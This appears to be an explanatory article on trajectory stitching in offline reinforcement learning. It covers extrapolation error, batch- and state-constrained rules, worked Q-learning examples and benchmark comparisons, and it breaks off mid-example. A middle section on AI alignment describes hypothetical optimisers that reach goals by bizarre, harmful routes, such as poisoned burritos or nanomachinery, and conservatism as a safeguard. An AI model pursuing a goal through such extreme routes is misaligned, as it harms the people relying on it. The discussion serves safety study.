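# Trajectory stitching: can an agent kept to familiar states make new plans?

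## Why would anyone keep an agent to familiar states?

Trajectory stitching joins pieces of recorded behaviour into a sequence that appears nowhere in the record. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a home cooking robot that has cooked one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers. If somebody asks for a soup with onions and carrots, the robot could probably learn to make it from the recordings of the other two, even though no recording contains that soup.

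Suppose the robot's makers add a rule that it may pass only through situations that resemble ones it has already been in. The robot may still be able to make the new soup, though the rule seems to forbid it. How much such a rule forbids matters to two groups. Engineers who train agents on old data use these rules because their agents otherwise perform badly. Some AI safety researchers have proposed similar rules to stop a capable system from reaching its goal by a bizarre and harmful route.

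### Nine crossings and two trips

A delivery robot works in a town with nine crossings, and streets join each crossing to its neighbours.

```
A — B — C
|   |   |
D — E — F
|   |   |
G — H — I
```

A *state* describes the agent's situation at one moment. In this example it is the crossing where the robot stands, though a real robot's state would also include its battery, its load and the traffic. An *action* is what the agent does in a state, which in this town means driving one block. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state ("at B, drive south"), and a *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions from a start to an end. The agent's task is to find the policy that yields the most reward over a whole trajectory.

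The robot has recordings of two trips, A–B–E–H–G and D–E–F. *Offline reinforcement learning* means learning a policy from a fixed set of recordings like this, without trying anything new in the world. People use it when trial and error is expensive or dangerous, as in treating patients or driving cars.

The *support* of the data is what the recordings cover. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) defines it over states. By that definition, the robot's support is seven crossings, all except C and I. If we count pairs of a state and an action instead, the support is a much smaller share of what is possible, since the two trips contain only six of the town's 24 one-block moves. A *familiar* state is one that occurs in the data or is close enough, by some stated measure, to one that does. On this map, requiring an exact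 match is enough.

A rule about familiarity can apply to whole trajectories, to state-action pairs or to states alone, and these give very different rules.

| Plan | Familiar as a whole trajectory? | Every state-action pair familiar? | Every state familiar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B–E–H–G | yes | yes | yes |
| A–B–E–F | no | yes | yes |
| A–D–G | no | no | yes |
| A–B–C–F | no | no | no |

The robot has driven every leg of the route A–B–E–F, going east from A, south from B and east from E, but never all on one trip. A is a familiar start and F a familiar end, but no recording goes from one to the other. A rule that restricts the agent to recorded state-action pairs allows this plan. Such rules are called *batch-constrained*, a term from Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. The looser *state-constrained* rule, from Hepburn, Jin and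 Montana (2024), *State-Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning*, permits an unrecorded action as long as it leads to a state in the data. It also allows A–D–G, a two-block route for a journey that took four blocks on the recorded trip.

### Why untried actions look too good

The engineers' reason for such rules is statistical. Many offline methods rest on an estimate written Q(s, a): the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. In Q-learning, a standard method, the algorithm repeatedly moves each estimate towards a target,

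r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, γ is a discount factor a little below 1, and the maximum runs over every action a′ available in s′. Some of those actions never occur in the data. For them the estimate is whatever number the algorithm started with, or whatever a neural network extrapolates from other cases. Even with a plain table of values, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, the maximum may land on an unseen action only because its random starting value was high.

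Invented numbers for crossing B show the effect. Driving south from B is worth 5, and the algorithm has estimated this correctly from the recording. Driving east or west is worth 3, but nobody has tried either, and each estimate is equally likely to be 4 too high or 4 too low. These errors average zero, but in three cases out of four at least one of the untried moves has an estimate of 7, and the robot then chooses a move worth 3 over one worth 5. The highest estimate at B averages 6.5, although the best move is worth only 5. The update then passes the excess back to A, because the estimate for A depends on the one for B.

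Fujimoto and colleagues call this *extrapolation error* and note that it isn't necessarily biased upward. The upward bias comes from choosing the action with the highest estimate, which favours overestimates. An agent that can act in the world can correct an overestimate. If it drives east from B and the trip earns less reward than estimated, the estimate falls. An offline agent never makes the trip, so the error stays and spreads with each round of training.

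Fujimoto and colleagues were surprised by how severe this problem was. They used a standard algorithm to train an agent on three fixed sets of data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The first held a million steps of deliberately noisy and varied behaviour. The second came from an agent that was still learning, and the offline agent trained alongside it with the same algorithm and the same data. The third held a million steps from a trained expert. In all three cases the offline agent did much worse than the agent whose behaviour it was learning from. The second case is the most telling, because the only relevant difference between the two agents was which one had chosen the actions, and the gap appeared in every trial. With the expert data, the offline agent soon began choosing non-expert actions whose values it had overestimated.

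The Hopper experiment used a small task and is old by the standards of the field, but *SMAC* (2026) still names errors in value estimation as the main problem that offline methods try to overcome. More data does not reliably fix these errors. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a simulated runner's performance rose and then collapsed as training went on, and larger datasets did not generally prevent the collapse. Agents that plan with a learned model of the world have a similar problem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy optimized for high predicted return can exploit the model's errors.

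All of this concerns unseen *actions*. During training the algorithm only evaluates states that occur in the data, so unseen *states* cause problems later, when the agent is deployed. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a policy trained to copy an expert, which has an error rate of ε on the recorded states and runs for H steps. The best general bound on its mistakes grows as H²ε, because a single mistake can take it to a state where training guarantees nothing, and it may keep making mistakes until the end. If the expert can also supply the right actions for the states the learner reaches, the bound grows only as Hε. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a hundred, H²ε is 100 and Hε is 1.

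The usual remedies keep the policy's actions close to the data, exclude unseen actions from the target, or lower the estimates for anything the data cover poorly. The last is called pessimism. If the algorithm subtracts 5 from every untried move at B, an estimate of 7 becomes 2 and the robot correctly drives south. However, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a pessimistic policy avoids thinly covered regions even where their true value is high. For example, if the robot's best customer lives at C, the robot will not discover this.

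The state-constrained rule lets unseen actions back in, but it can still avoid overestimation, depending on what the algorithm estimates. *Model-based trajectory stitching for improved behavioural cloning and its applications* (2022) describes a method that generates new actions between familiar states but assigns values only to states in the data. The new action D–G then needs no value of its own, though the algorithm does have to know that driving south from D leads to G.

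### The burrito and the nanomachine

Better estimates would remove the engineers' reason for keeping an agent to familiar states, but not the reason that comes from AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to do what people intend. An agent may correctly predict what each action will do and still pursue the wrong goal, because the examples it learned from fit more than one goal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a response called conservatism, which Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* explains with a guessing game. Someone has a class of numbers in mind. When asked, they say that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. "All odd numbers" fits these answers and is simple, but it also includes −1 and 9 to the power of 999, which resemble the four known members only in being odd. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" also fits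 and includes only nine numbers. "Primes between 3 and 19" includes seven and takes slightly longer to describe. A list of the four known members includes nothing new, but it is no longer a simple rule. A *conservative concept* stays simple while counting as few things as possible as instances.

The reason to keep an agent to familiar states is that a maximiser may push the world into extreme ones. An early proposal was to train an AI on smiling faces as examples of good outcomes. A powerful optimiser that learned the simplest concept fitting those examples might fill the world with molecule-sized smiley faces, since it could make far more of those than of real smiles. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's more general point that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an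 optimiser will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those variables.

Yudkowsky's main example is the burrito problem, in which an AI must make a burrito that is safe to eat after seeing five burritos and five things that are not burritos. If none of the five non-burritos was a poisoned burrito, the simplest rule that fits the examples doesn't exclude poison. The trainers could add a burrito laced with botulinum toxin to the negative examples, but the AI might still make one containing ricin or, if they ruled that out too, a radioactive isotope of iodine. With a conservative concept, the trainers don't have to list every poison, because the AI should make a burrito much like the five good ones, none of which contained any. The burrito itself has to be similar, not just the camera's image of it, since a poisoned burrito can look the same as a safe one.

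The concept must not be too narrow either. Taylor and colleagues imagine an AI that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers. With the narrowest possible concept, it could not make a new screwdriver, because it cannot duplicate any of the 10,000 exactly. They want a concept somewhere between the simplest and the narrowest, and they admit it is unclear whether any natural category lies there.

A conservative concept restricts what the agent brings about. Yudkowsky adds a separate idea, *conservative planning*, which restricts how the agent brings it about. The agent prefers plans whose steps resemble those of plans already seen or approved. To make a burrito, a conservative planner buys ingredients at a shop and cooks them rather than building nanomachinery to assemble one. In another of his examples, an AI watches human players run around in a game and must then get a box to the far end of a room. The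 AI can fly, but a conservative plan keeps to the ground because the human players did. He offers this as one safeguard among several, partly to cover loopholes in the others. If a flaw in an AI's instructions led it to plan on turning all nearby matter into pink cars, a step such as taking stars apart for materials would at least count as unfamiliar.

A plan has an *end state*, which it is meant to bring about, and *intermediate states*, which it passes through on the way. A rule can restrict either kind of state without restricting the other. If the nanomachine delivers an ordinary burrito, the end state is familiar but the route is strange. A cook who makes a poisonous burrito in an ordinary kitchen reaches an unfamiliar end state by a familiar route. On the map, A–B–C–F passes through an unfamiliar crossing and ends at a familiar one, while A–B–C passes only through familiar ground and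 ends somewhere new. Much of the dispute over whether these rules are worth their drawbacks depends on this difference. Someone who wants a new kind of medicine wants an unfamiliar end state by definition, but may have no objection to reaching it through ordinary laboratory work.

### Does anything remain except imitation?

If an agent must keep to whole trajectories that are familiar, it can only repeat what somebody has already done. The delivery robot could drive only its two recorded trips. An agent that merely copies recorded actions, a method called *behavioural cloning*, has a related limit, since it cannot tell a good recorded action from a poor one. Levine and colleagues say that "the whole point" of offline reinforcement learning is to do something different from the recorded behaviour, and presumably better.

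An agent kept to familiar states can still make a new plan by visiting them in a new order, as in A–B–E–F. Suppose the recorded trips come from two drivers with fixed habits, one who always goes from A to G and one who always goes from D to F. A thousand more days of recording would never produce a trip from A to F. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024) makes the general point that some learning methods can find paths that the policies behind the data would never produce, however many samples were collected.

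An agent that puts familiar steps in a new order can also be more skilled than the one it learned from. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, in the finite, deterministic case, batch-constrained Q-learning does at least as well as the recorded behaviour from any state in the data, and it can do better. How much better depends on whether the agent must match how often actions appear in the data (their *frequencies*) or only has to choose actions that appear there at all (the *support*). Levine and colleagues describe a toy corridor in which the recorded agent nearly always steps left but the best policy must step right. A learner that has to match the frequencies seldom reaches the goal, while one that only has to stay within the support can take the rare right-hand step every time and finds the best route. In *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble*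 (2021), a pessimistic method trained only on the output of a random policy produced an agent that could run moderately well, although nobody had shown it running. Random behaviour leaves few actions unseen, though. The two delivery trips cover far fewer, and no reordering of them will take the robot to C.

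## How does joining old segments give a plan nobody has carried out?

An offline learner can find an unrecorded route without trying it or writing it out. It needs an estimate of how good each state is and a rule for updating that estimate from those of the states that follow. This is called *temporal-difference learning*, and Q-learning is one form of it.

### Two logs and one new route

Suppose the data hold two short trips (the letters have nothing to do with the town map):

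```
A → M → X    reward 1 on reaching X
B → M → G    reward 10 on reaching G
```

Each trip ends at its last state, no other step gives a reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. M is a *waypoint*, a state that two trajectories share, where a learner can join one to the other. The update again uses the Q-learning target r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), but takes the maximum only over actions that were taken in s′ in the data.

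V(s) is the value of the best recorded action in state s. X and G have a value of 0 because nothing happens after them. The data contain two moves from M, one to X worth 1 and one to G worth 10, so V(M) = 10. The only recorded move from A is to M. It earns nothing itself, so V(A) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The recorded trip from A, which ended at X, was worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

A policy that takes the best recorded action in each state now drives from A to M and from M to G. Together, the logs contain all three states and both moves, but neither contains the full route. The algorithm never evaluated the route as a whole. It may have needed two passes through the data, because if it updates A before M, M's value is still 0 and A's value doesn't change until the next pass.

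Other ways of estimating value give different answers from the same two logs.

| Method | V(A) | V(B) | V(M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the outcomes of whole recorded trips (Monte Carlo) | 0.9 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Temporal-difference, averaging over the recorded moves | 4.95 | 4.95 | 5.5 |
| Temporal-difference, taking the best recorded move (Q-learning) | 9 | 9 | 10 |

In *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, Greydanus and Olah (2019) trace the difference to the paths each method averages over. Monte Carlo estimation averages over real trajectories, and none of them leads from A to G, so the reward of 10 never affects A's estimated value. Temporal-difference learning averages over every path an agent could follow by switching trajectories where they cross. Q-learning keeps only the best of those paths.

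Fujimoto and colleagues prove that ordinary Q-learning, without the restriction, finds the best policy for a substitute world built from the data. In that world, a recorded action leads to each next state as often as it did in the data. An unrecorded action ends the episode immediately and gives a reward equal to the action's starting value, so an untried action can look too good even when the values are stored in a simple table.

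It also matters that X and G result from different actions. Suppose instead that the agent opens a box at M, and the box holds 1 on one recorded occasion and 10 on the other. The substitute world then gives each result half the time, so M is worth 5.5 and A is worth 4.95. The agent cannot plan to get the 10, because it cannot choose what the box holds. Two recordings are also poor evidence that the odds are even.

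### Ten trips, a million routes

Two trips that cross once give four routes, two of which are new. Here the new ones are A→M→G and B→M→X. The two delivery trips in the town also cross once, at E, so they give the new routes D–E–H–G and A–B–E–F.

The number grows quickly. If n trajectories pass through the same m waypoints in the same order, the waypoints cut each trajectory into m + 1 segments. The agent can choose any of the n segments on each leg, so there are n^(m+1) routes. Ten logs with five shared waypoints give 10⁶, or a million, and only ten of those are recorded. Most of the rest are patchworks:

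| Changes from one log to another | Number of routes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 450 |
| 2 | 8,100 |
| 3 | 72,900 |
| 4 | 328,050 |
| 5 | 590,490 |

The learner can find the best route by comparing 60 segments instead of a million routes. It can start with the last leg, pick the best of the ten segments there, and use that segment's result as the value of the fifth waypoint. It then does the same for each earlier leg, working backward. This works because the best choice at a waypoint doesn't depend on how the agent got there.

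A million is the total across all starts and destinations. If every log has its own start and destination, an agent at a given start can take 100,000 routes, 10,000 of them to each destination.

The formula also depends on strong assumptions. Every log has to pass through all five waypoints in order, and the ten segments on each leg have to be different. If all ten drivers take the same road between the second waypoint and the third, that leg offers no choice and the total falls to 100,000. The logs also must not meet anywhere else, because extra meetings would add routes. Finally, an action that worked once has to work again.

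Joining segments assumes that the description of a waypoint includes everything that affects what can happen next, and this is the assumption most likely to fail unnoticed. If the driver from B reached M with the key to a gate at G, and the driver from A has no key, the table of values will include the route A→M→G even though the driver from A can't complete it. Outside small, simple environments, trajectories also rarely meet exactly, as Bortkiewicz and colleagues point out, so the number of joined routes depends on how close two states must be to be treated as the same.

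When a learner has more routes to choose from, more of them will have succeeded only by luck. Greydanus and Olah imagine a gambler who plays a hundred slot machines and hits the jackpot on machine 43. Q-learning would value the casino at that jackpot. Limiting the learner to recorded actions doesn't prevent this error, since the gambler did play machine 43.

Stitching can make this worse. Suppose the ten segments on each leg are equally good, and their recorded rewards differ only by chance, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking of the ten will look about 1.5 better than it is. A route made of the best-looking segment on each of six legs will look about 9 better (ignoring the discount). The best-looking of the ten whole trips would look only about 4 better, because good and bad luck partly cancel within a trip. One remedy is to have a friend play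 the same machines and use the friend's winnings on machine 43 as the estimate. Greydanus and Olah use this example to explain Double Q-learning, which chooses an action with one set of estimates and values it with another.

### One word for three abilities

Researchers use "stitching" for several things that temporal-difference learning does well. Raj Ghugare and colleagues distinguish three of them in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*.

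The first ability is finding a good path that is rare in the data. If one of a thousand trips went from A through M to G, a Monte Carlo learner at A has a single example of that path. A temporal-difference learner can also use every other trip that went from M to G, wherever it started. This makes it more data-efficient, though a Monte Carlo learner could catch up with enough data.

Stitching can also mean evaluating a policy other than the one that produced the data, then repeatedly improving on it. The recorded drivers earned 5.5 on average from M onwards. Q-learning calculates what a driver who always chose G would earn and can then use that figure to improve decisions made before M. Ghugare and colleagues credit only Q-learning with this ability among the temporal-difference methods they discuss. SARSA, a variant that estimates the value of the recorded behaviour itself, lacks it.

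The third ability is connecting a start with a goal when no single trajectory contains both. Both SARSA and Q-learning can do this. In the table of values above, the averaging method gives A some credit for the reward at G, although nobody went from A to G. This ability matters most for an agent kept to familiar states, because it lets the agent make journeys that nobody made in the recordings.

### A pair that more data never supplies

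Ghugare and colleagues call the third ability *combinatorial generalisation* and define it by comparing two sets of start–goal pairs. They assume that several policies produced the data. Each trip follows one policy, chosen at the start by a factor h that the logs don't record, such as who was driving or where they wanted to go.

To get the first set of pairs, take any state in a recorded trip together with a state that comes later in the same trip. These are the pairs a learner sees in training. To get the second set, run a blended policy and take pairs from its trips in the same way. The blended policy is what behavioural cloning produces from the pooled logs, since in every state it takes each action as often as the logs do:

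β(a | s) = Σₕ βₕ(a | s) · p(h | s),

where βₕ is the policy that goes with h, and p(h | s) is the chance that a trip passing through s came from that policy. The measure of combinatorial generalisation is then

average success on the blended policy's pairs − average success on the recorded policies' pairs.

A score close to zero means the learner does as well on the new combinations as on the old ones. A learner that cannot stitch scores well below zero.

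The two sets can differ. By an established theorem, the blended policy visits each state as often, on average, as the policies that produced the data. But the theorem covers only individual states, and a counterexample with five states shows that the result doesn't extend to pairs of states.

The states are numbered 1 to 5, and the only actions are "right" and "up". One policy goes up, along 2→3→5, and the other goes right, along 1→3→4. Each supplies half the data. At state 3 the blended policy goes up or right equally often, so half of its trips from 2 end at 4, though no recorded trip from 2 does. This is the same as the earlier example of the two logs, with 2, 3 and 4 in place of A, M and G.

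Recording more trips doesn't help, just as the town's two drivers with fixed habits would never produce a trip from A to F. The hidden factor stays the same for the whole trip, so a driver who starts at 2 always goes up at 3. More data would eventually include a pair that occurs once in ten thousand trips, but the missing pair has a probability of zero.

A driver who changes habits on the way would supply the missing pair. Ghugare and colleagues consider a series of policies that switch from one recorded habit to another once, twice, and so on. The last policy in the series switches at every step, and this is the blended policy. They prove that allowing one more switch never removes a goal from the set that the agent can reach, because the extra switch happens at a random time and there is always some chance that it comes too late to matter. In that case, the agent reaches whatever it would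 have reached without the switch.

Whether further switches make new goals reachable depends on how the logs overlap. If ten logs all share five waypoints, a single switch can link every start to every destination, which adds 90 new pairs to the ten recorded ones. Further switches add hundreds of thousands of routes but no new pairs. But if one log runs from P to Q, another from Q to R and a third from R to S, going from P to S takes two switches.

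A system that learns only by copying cannot reliably fill the gap. In *outcome-conditioned behavioural cloning*, which is popular because it is simple, the system learns to predict the recorded action from the current state and a goal reached later in the same trip. In the five-state logs, the action is "right" every time the goal is 4, so the system can fit the data perfectly with the rule "if the goal is 4, go right". That rule is wrong from state 2, because the agent must first go up to state 3.

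Ghugare and colleagues saw this happen in a similar five-state world. They trained a Decision Transformer, a sequence model that predicts actions from the recent history and the desired outcome, ten times. Three of the ten models reached the unseen goal, but only because they had learned always to go up from the starting state, whatever the goal was. The other seven had learned to go right whenever the goal was 4, whatever state they were in. When the researchers made the recorded behaviour more varied, so that "always go up" no longer fitted the data, all ten failed, so the three earlier successes were luck. The experiment shows how copying can go wrong, though this is a toy world and larger tests of trained agents are less one-sided.

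Asking for a high reward instead of a particular goal causes the same problem. In the example of the two logs, someone might ask such a model for a total reward of 10 starting from A, but the only recorded trip from A earned 1. *DaCe-DT* (2026) describes this pattern, in which one trajectory starts well and fails later while another starts badly and ends well. The combined reward is outside the data, and requesting it can lead a Decision Transformer to follow the poorer path. A model that takes the history as input may also go wrong at M because "A, then M" always continues to X in its data.

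### Joining in the values or in the data

In the two-log example, the full trip A→M→G doesn't exist until the agent drives it, and before that there are only numbers attached to states. Researchers call this *implicit* stitching. In *explicit* stitching, an algorithm finds where trajectories can be joined and usually adds the joined trajectories to the data, so even a learner that only copies can use them.

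The name Trajectory Stitching comes from Hepburn and Montana (2022), in *Model-based Trajectory Stitching for Improved Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their method goes through each log step by step. For a recorded move from state s to state s′, it searches the other logs for a different next state ŝ′ that meets two conditions:

- p(ŝ′ | s) ≥ p(s′ | s), so that a learned model of the world rates the new next state as at least as likely to follow s as the old one;
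- V(ŝ′) > V(s′), so that the new next state promises more reward.

If both hold, another model generates the action most likely to lead from s to ŝ′. The new trajectory follows the first log up to s, takes the generated action, and continues along the second log from ŝ′. The algorithm repeats the search from there until it finds no further improvement, and the resulting trajectory replaces the first log. Another network estimates the reward for the new step, since nobody has observed it.

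In the two logs, if the 1 and the 10 are rewards for being in X and in G, then G has the higher value. X and G follow M equally often, so both conditions hold, and A→M→G replaces A→M→X. Behavioural cloning on the new data goes from M to G every time, whereas on the old data it would do so half the time.

In this case the connecting action was already in the data, but the method doesn't require that. It can connect two logs that share no state if a single action can take the agent from a state in the first to a state in the second. Every state in the result still comes from the data. By contrast, according to *Model-based trajectory stitching for improved behavioural cloning and its applications*, an earlier method called Best Action Trajectory Stitching tries out actions in a learned model until it comes near a recorded state, and on the way it may pass through states that aren't in the data.

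*ASTRO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an explicit method, also builds longer bridges. It addresses the problem that value cannot pass between logs that share no state. Suppose the second log had gone B→N→G and missed M. Q-learning would raise the values of N and B, but A's value would stay at 0.9, because no recorded move leads from the first log to the second. Adding a one-step bridge from M to N would raise V(M) to 9 and V(A) to 8.1.

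ASTRO builds such bridges by first learning to estimate how many steps separate any two states. It then searches for a recorded state about the right number of steps from the end of one segment, and leaves a gap of that length. A generative model proposes actions to fill the gap, and a second model predicts where those actions would lead. The difference between the predicted and intended states guides the next proposal. ASTRO adds the trajectories produced by this explicit stitching to the original data. A standard offline algorithm then learns from both, stitching implicitly as it carries value across the new links.

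Ghugare and colleagues propose a simpler remedy that changes only the goals. In one recorded example, the agent at A drives to M, with M as its goal. The second log also passes through M and later reaches G. The algorithm replaces the goal M with G and keeps the action the same, so the learner now has an example of what to do at A when the goal is G. In practice, the two logs only need to visit states in the same cluster of similar states. If nearby states are about equally easy to reach, each swap corresponds roughly to a single switch between logs. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) extends this idea by using a learned model to generate the new goals. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) instead changes how the learner represents states, without adding generated data.

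| Method | Where the joint appears | Adds unrecorded actions? | Adds unrecorded states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning restricted to recorded actions | value estimates | no | no |
| Ghugare and colleagues' goal swapping | goals in the training examples | no | no |
| Hepburn and Montana's Trajectory Stitching | new trajectories | yes | no |
| ASTRO | new trajectories | yes | yes |

Researchers draw the line between implicit and explicit stitching differently. Baek, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, group similar states from different logs into the nodes of a graph and search it for the shortest path to the goal. The nodes on that path become subgoals for a policy that has learned to cover short distances. They call this explicit stitching because a search chooses where to join the segments. Yu and colleagues list the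 same method as implicit, presumably because the joining happens during planning and adds no trajectories to the data.

For an agent kept to familiar states, it matters whether stitching adds the joints to the data. Implicit stitching with recorded actions leaves the data unchanged, so anyone can check each step of the new plan against something that really happened. Explicit stitching can add steps that never happened and may be impossible. On one simulated maze task, Yu and colleagues found that ASTRO's generated bridges violated the environment's dynamics 5.3% of the time, compared with 17.4% for an approach that plans the states first and then infers the actions. A rule that counts everything in the enlarged data as familiar will approve the added steps, including any that are impossible.

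## What can an agent reach if only states, and not actions, must be familiar?

The state-constrained rule lets the delivery robot take the short cut A–D–G, which the batch-constrained rule forbids because nobody drove either block. Hepburn and colleagues based a learning method on the state-constrained rule and proved how it compares with the batch-constrained one. Their setting is the closest formal version of an agent that must keep to familiar states but may take new actions.

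### Choosing the next state instead of the next action

A state s′ is *reachable* from s if some action takes the agent from s to s′ with certainty. The data don't have to contain that action, so D is reachable from A.

The method then assigns values to pairs of states. Q(s, s′) is the total reward to expect from moving from s to s′ and choosing well afterwards. The agent picks the best next state, and an *inverse model*, which infers the action that connects two states, supplies the action, so untried actions need no values of their own. The learning target closely resembles the batch-constrained one:

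- batch-constrained: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), over the actions a′ that the data contain for state s′
- state-constrained: r + γ · max Q(s′, s″), over the states s″ that are reachable from s′ and occur anywhere in the data

Suppose that reaching G earns 10, nothing else earns anything, and γ is 0.9. The two rules then give these values:

| Start | Batch-constrained | State-constrained |
|---|---|---|
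| A | 7.29, by A–B–E–H–G | 9, by A–D–G |
| D | 8.1, by D–E–H–G | 10, by D–G |
| F | no move available | 8.1, by F–E–H–G |

The batch-constrained robot is stuck at F because the only recorded trip to reach F ended there. There are 16 one-block moves between the seven familiar crossings, and the logs contain six of them. The state-constrained robot can use all 16, so it can drive from any of the seven crossings to any other. The batch-constrained robot cannot get to A from any other crossing because no recorded move leads there.

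Hepburn and colleagues prove that in a deterministic world, where each action has one fixed result, the state-constrained policy is never worse than the batch-constrained one from any state in the data. Every recorded move connects two states in the data, so the state-constrained agent has every option that the batch-constrained agent has. If it has no others, the two rules give the same policy. An extra option in a state either raises that state's value or leaves it unchanged, and the same is true for the states that lead to it.

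The looser rule also needs less data. To guarantee the best policy everywhere, it needs every state to appear at least once, whereas the batch-constrained guarantee may need every state-action pair. In the town, that means nine crossings instead of 24 moves. Hepburn and colleagues suggest that a later version might learn from video, which shows states but not the actions that connect them.

The theorem depends heavily on the world being deterministic. For worlds with chance, the paper suggests counting a state as reachable if it is the most likely result of some action. This would weaken the restriction to familiar states. Suppose driving south from B leads to E six times in ten, and a diversion sends the robot to C, a crossing it has never seen, the other four times. The move would be allowed because E is the most likely result, even though the robot would end up somewhere unfamiliar four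 times in ten.

### Four logs in a maze

Hepburn and colleagues compared the two rules in a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching a star gives 10. The data consist of four trajectories that together visit 57 different cells. The batch-constrained agent could reach the star from 11 of those cells, no better than behavioural cloning, while the state-constrained agent could reach it from all 57.

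The gap is large because the logs contain few cells in which the recorded agent took more than one action. Where two logged paths run side by side without crossing, only the state-constrained agent can step from one to the other.

However, the researchers told the state-constrained agent something that the logs don't contain, which is that any cell one block away is reachable. By this rule even the walls count as reachable, and the agent avoids them only because no log contains a wall cell. The method works in this maze because the walls fill whole cells, so nothing separates two neighbouring cells that the logs contain. If a thin fence stood between two such cells, the agent would plan to walk through it.

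The theorem also assumes that reachability is known. Suppose the council has closed the street between D and G and the robot's map doesn't show this. The state-constrained robot values A at 9, drives to D and finds that it cannot continue. The batch-constrained robot takes the longer road and arrives. The guarantee that the state-constrained agent never does worse therefore holds only if the agent is right about which states it can move between.

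### When the agent has to estimate what is reachable

For a walking robot, nobody can list which positions and speeds can follow which, so Hepburn and colleagues built StaCQ, a version that uses neural networks to estimate reachability from the data. To test whether a recorded state ŝ can follow s, the inverse model gives an action that should lead from s to ŝ. A *forward model* then predicts where that action would lead. If the prediction is close enough to ŝ, the algorithm treats ŝ as reachable. In Hepburn and colleagues' 2024 preprint, this means that every feature of the predicted state is off by less than 10% of the range that random actions could produce.

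Even rare mistakes in this test can matter, because the agent looks for the most valuable state that passes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 recorded states pass the test for some s, and each has an independent 2% chance of being unreachable. The chance that at least one is unreachable is 87%. If an unreachable state has the highest value, the agent will aim for it. This resembles the overestimation of untried actions, except that the error is now about where an action leads.

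StaCQ also applies the restriction loosely. It trains the policy to seek high value but penalises it for landing far from the best reachable state in the data, and a setting controls how much each goal counts. The policy can therefore reach states that are near the recorded ones but not among them.

Hepburn and colleagues tested StaCQ on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data from simulated robots. The locomotion tasks involve three robots that hop, walk or run, with three datasets each. In the AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot must cross a maze and earns a reward only at the goal. The scores below are totals, with each dataset scaled so that an expert gets about 100.

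| Method | Locomotion (9 datasets) | AntMaze (6 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 432.4 | 118.8 |
| BCQ, the batch-constrained method of Fujimoto and colleagues | 602.2 | 114.0 |
| IQL (implicit Q-learning), a stronger batch-constrained method | 692.6 | 378.0 |
| StaCQ | 813.0 | 319.8 |

These are the figures published in 2025. The preprint gave StaCQ 813.4 and 309.6, so the picture hardly changed.

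On locomotion, StaCQ averages 90 per dataset and IQL 77. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the state-constrained rule, because StaCQ also has learned models of the world, four value networks and a setting tuned for each environment. The AntMaze results are more informative because a robot crossing a maze needs to join routes. In the smallest maze, StaCQ and IQL are about equal. On the four datasets from the medium and large mazes, BCQ scores zero every time, StaCQ totals 166 and IQL totals 228. Being allowed to take untried actions may well explain part of StaCQ's lead over BCQ, but IQL scored higher than both without being allowed to. Hepburn and colleagues think IQL's way of turning values into a policy may suit tasks with rare rewards. They also note that methods with learned models of the world generally struggle in these mazes. StaCQ's maze results also varied a lot, with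 a standard deviation of about 27 points across five training runs in both medium-maze tasks.

*Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) loosens the restriction on actions without removing it, by allowing actions in a neighbourhood of the recorded ones. It criticises methods that use only recorded actions as too conservative when the data lack nearly optimal actions, which is common when an agent has many actions to choose from. This criticism also supports the state-constrained approach. But an action close to a recorded one doesn't always lead to a state close to a recorded one. For example, turning the wheel slightly more sharply can put a car in a ditch. The state-constrained test is applied to the state an action leads to, so it requires a model that can predict that state.

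### A familiar step can lead out of the data

Checking the next state isn't always enough to keep an agent among familiar states. Suppose the street from E to F is one-way and stopping at F is illegal. F is a familiar crossing, so a robot at E may drive there. It must then continue to C or I, neither of which it has seen, so it can't avoid entering an unfamiliar state.

The value estimates don't reliably prevent this, because they measure reward, not whether the robot can stay within the data. If F offers a good reward, the estimates can steer the robot there. Logs often contain states like this, since every recording stops somewhere and its last state may have no familiar successor.

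Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, show that looking a few steps ahead doesn't solve the problem either. In their example, an agent stands at 0 on a number line and earns 1 for each step right and −1 for each step left. Take the version in which the planner looks three steps ahead:

```
−3 ← −2 ← −1 ← 0 → 1 → 2 → 3
stay                       one of many
put                        random moves
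```

The data come from short games that start at 0. In half of them, the player walks left to −3 and stays there. In the other half, the player walks right to 3 and makes one move chosen at random from, say, a hundred. Each step toward −3 or 3 makes up 1/8 of the data, as does staying at −3. Each of the hundred moves at 3 makes up only 1/800.

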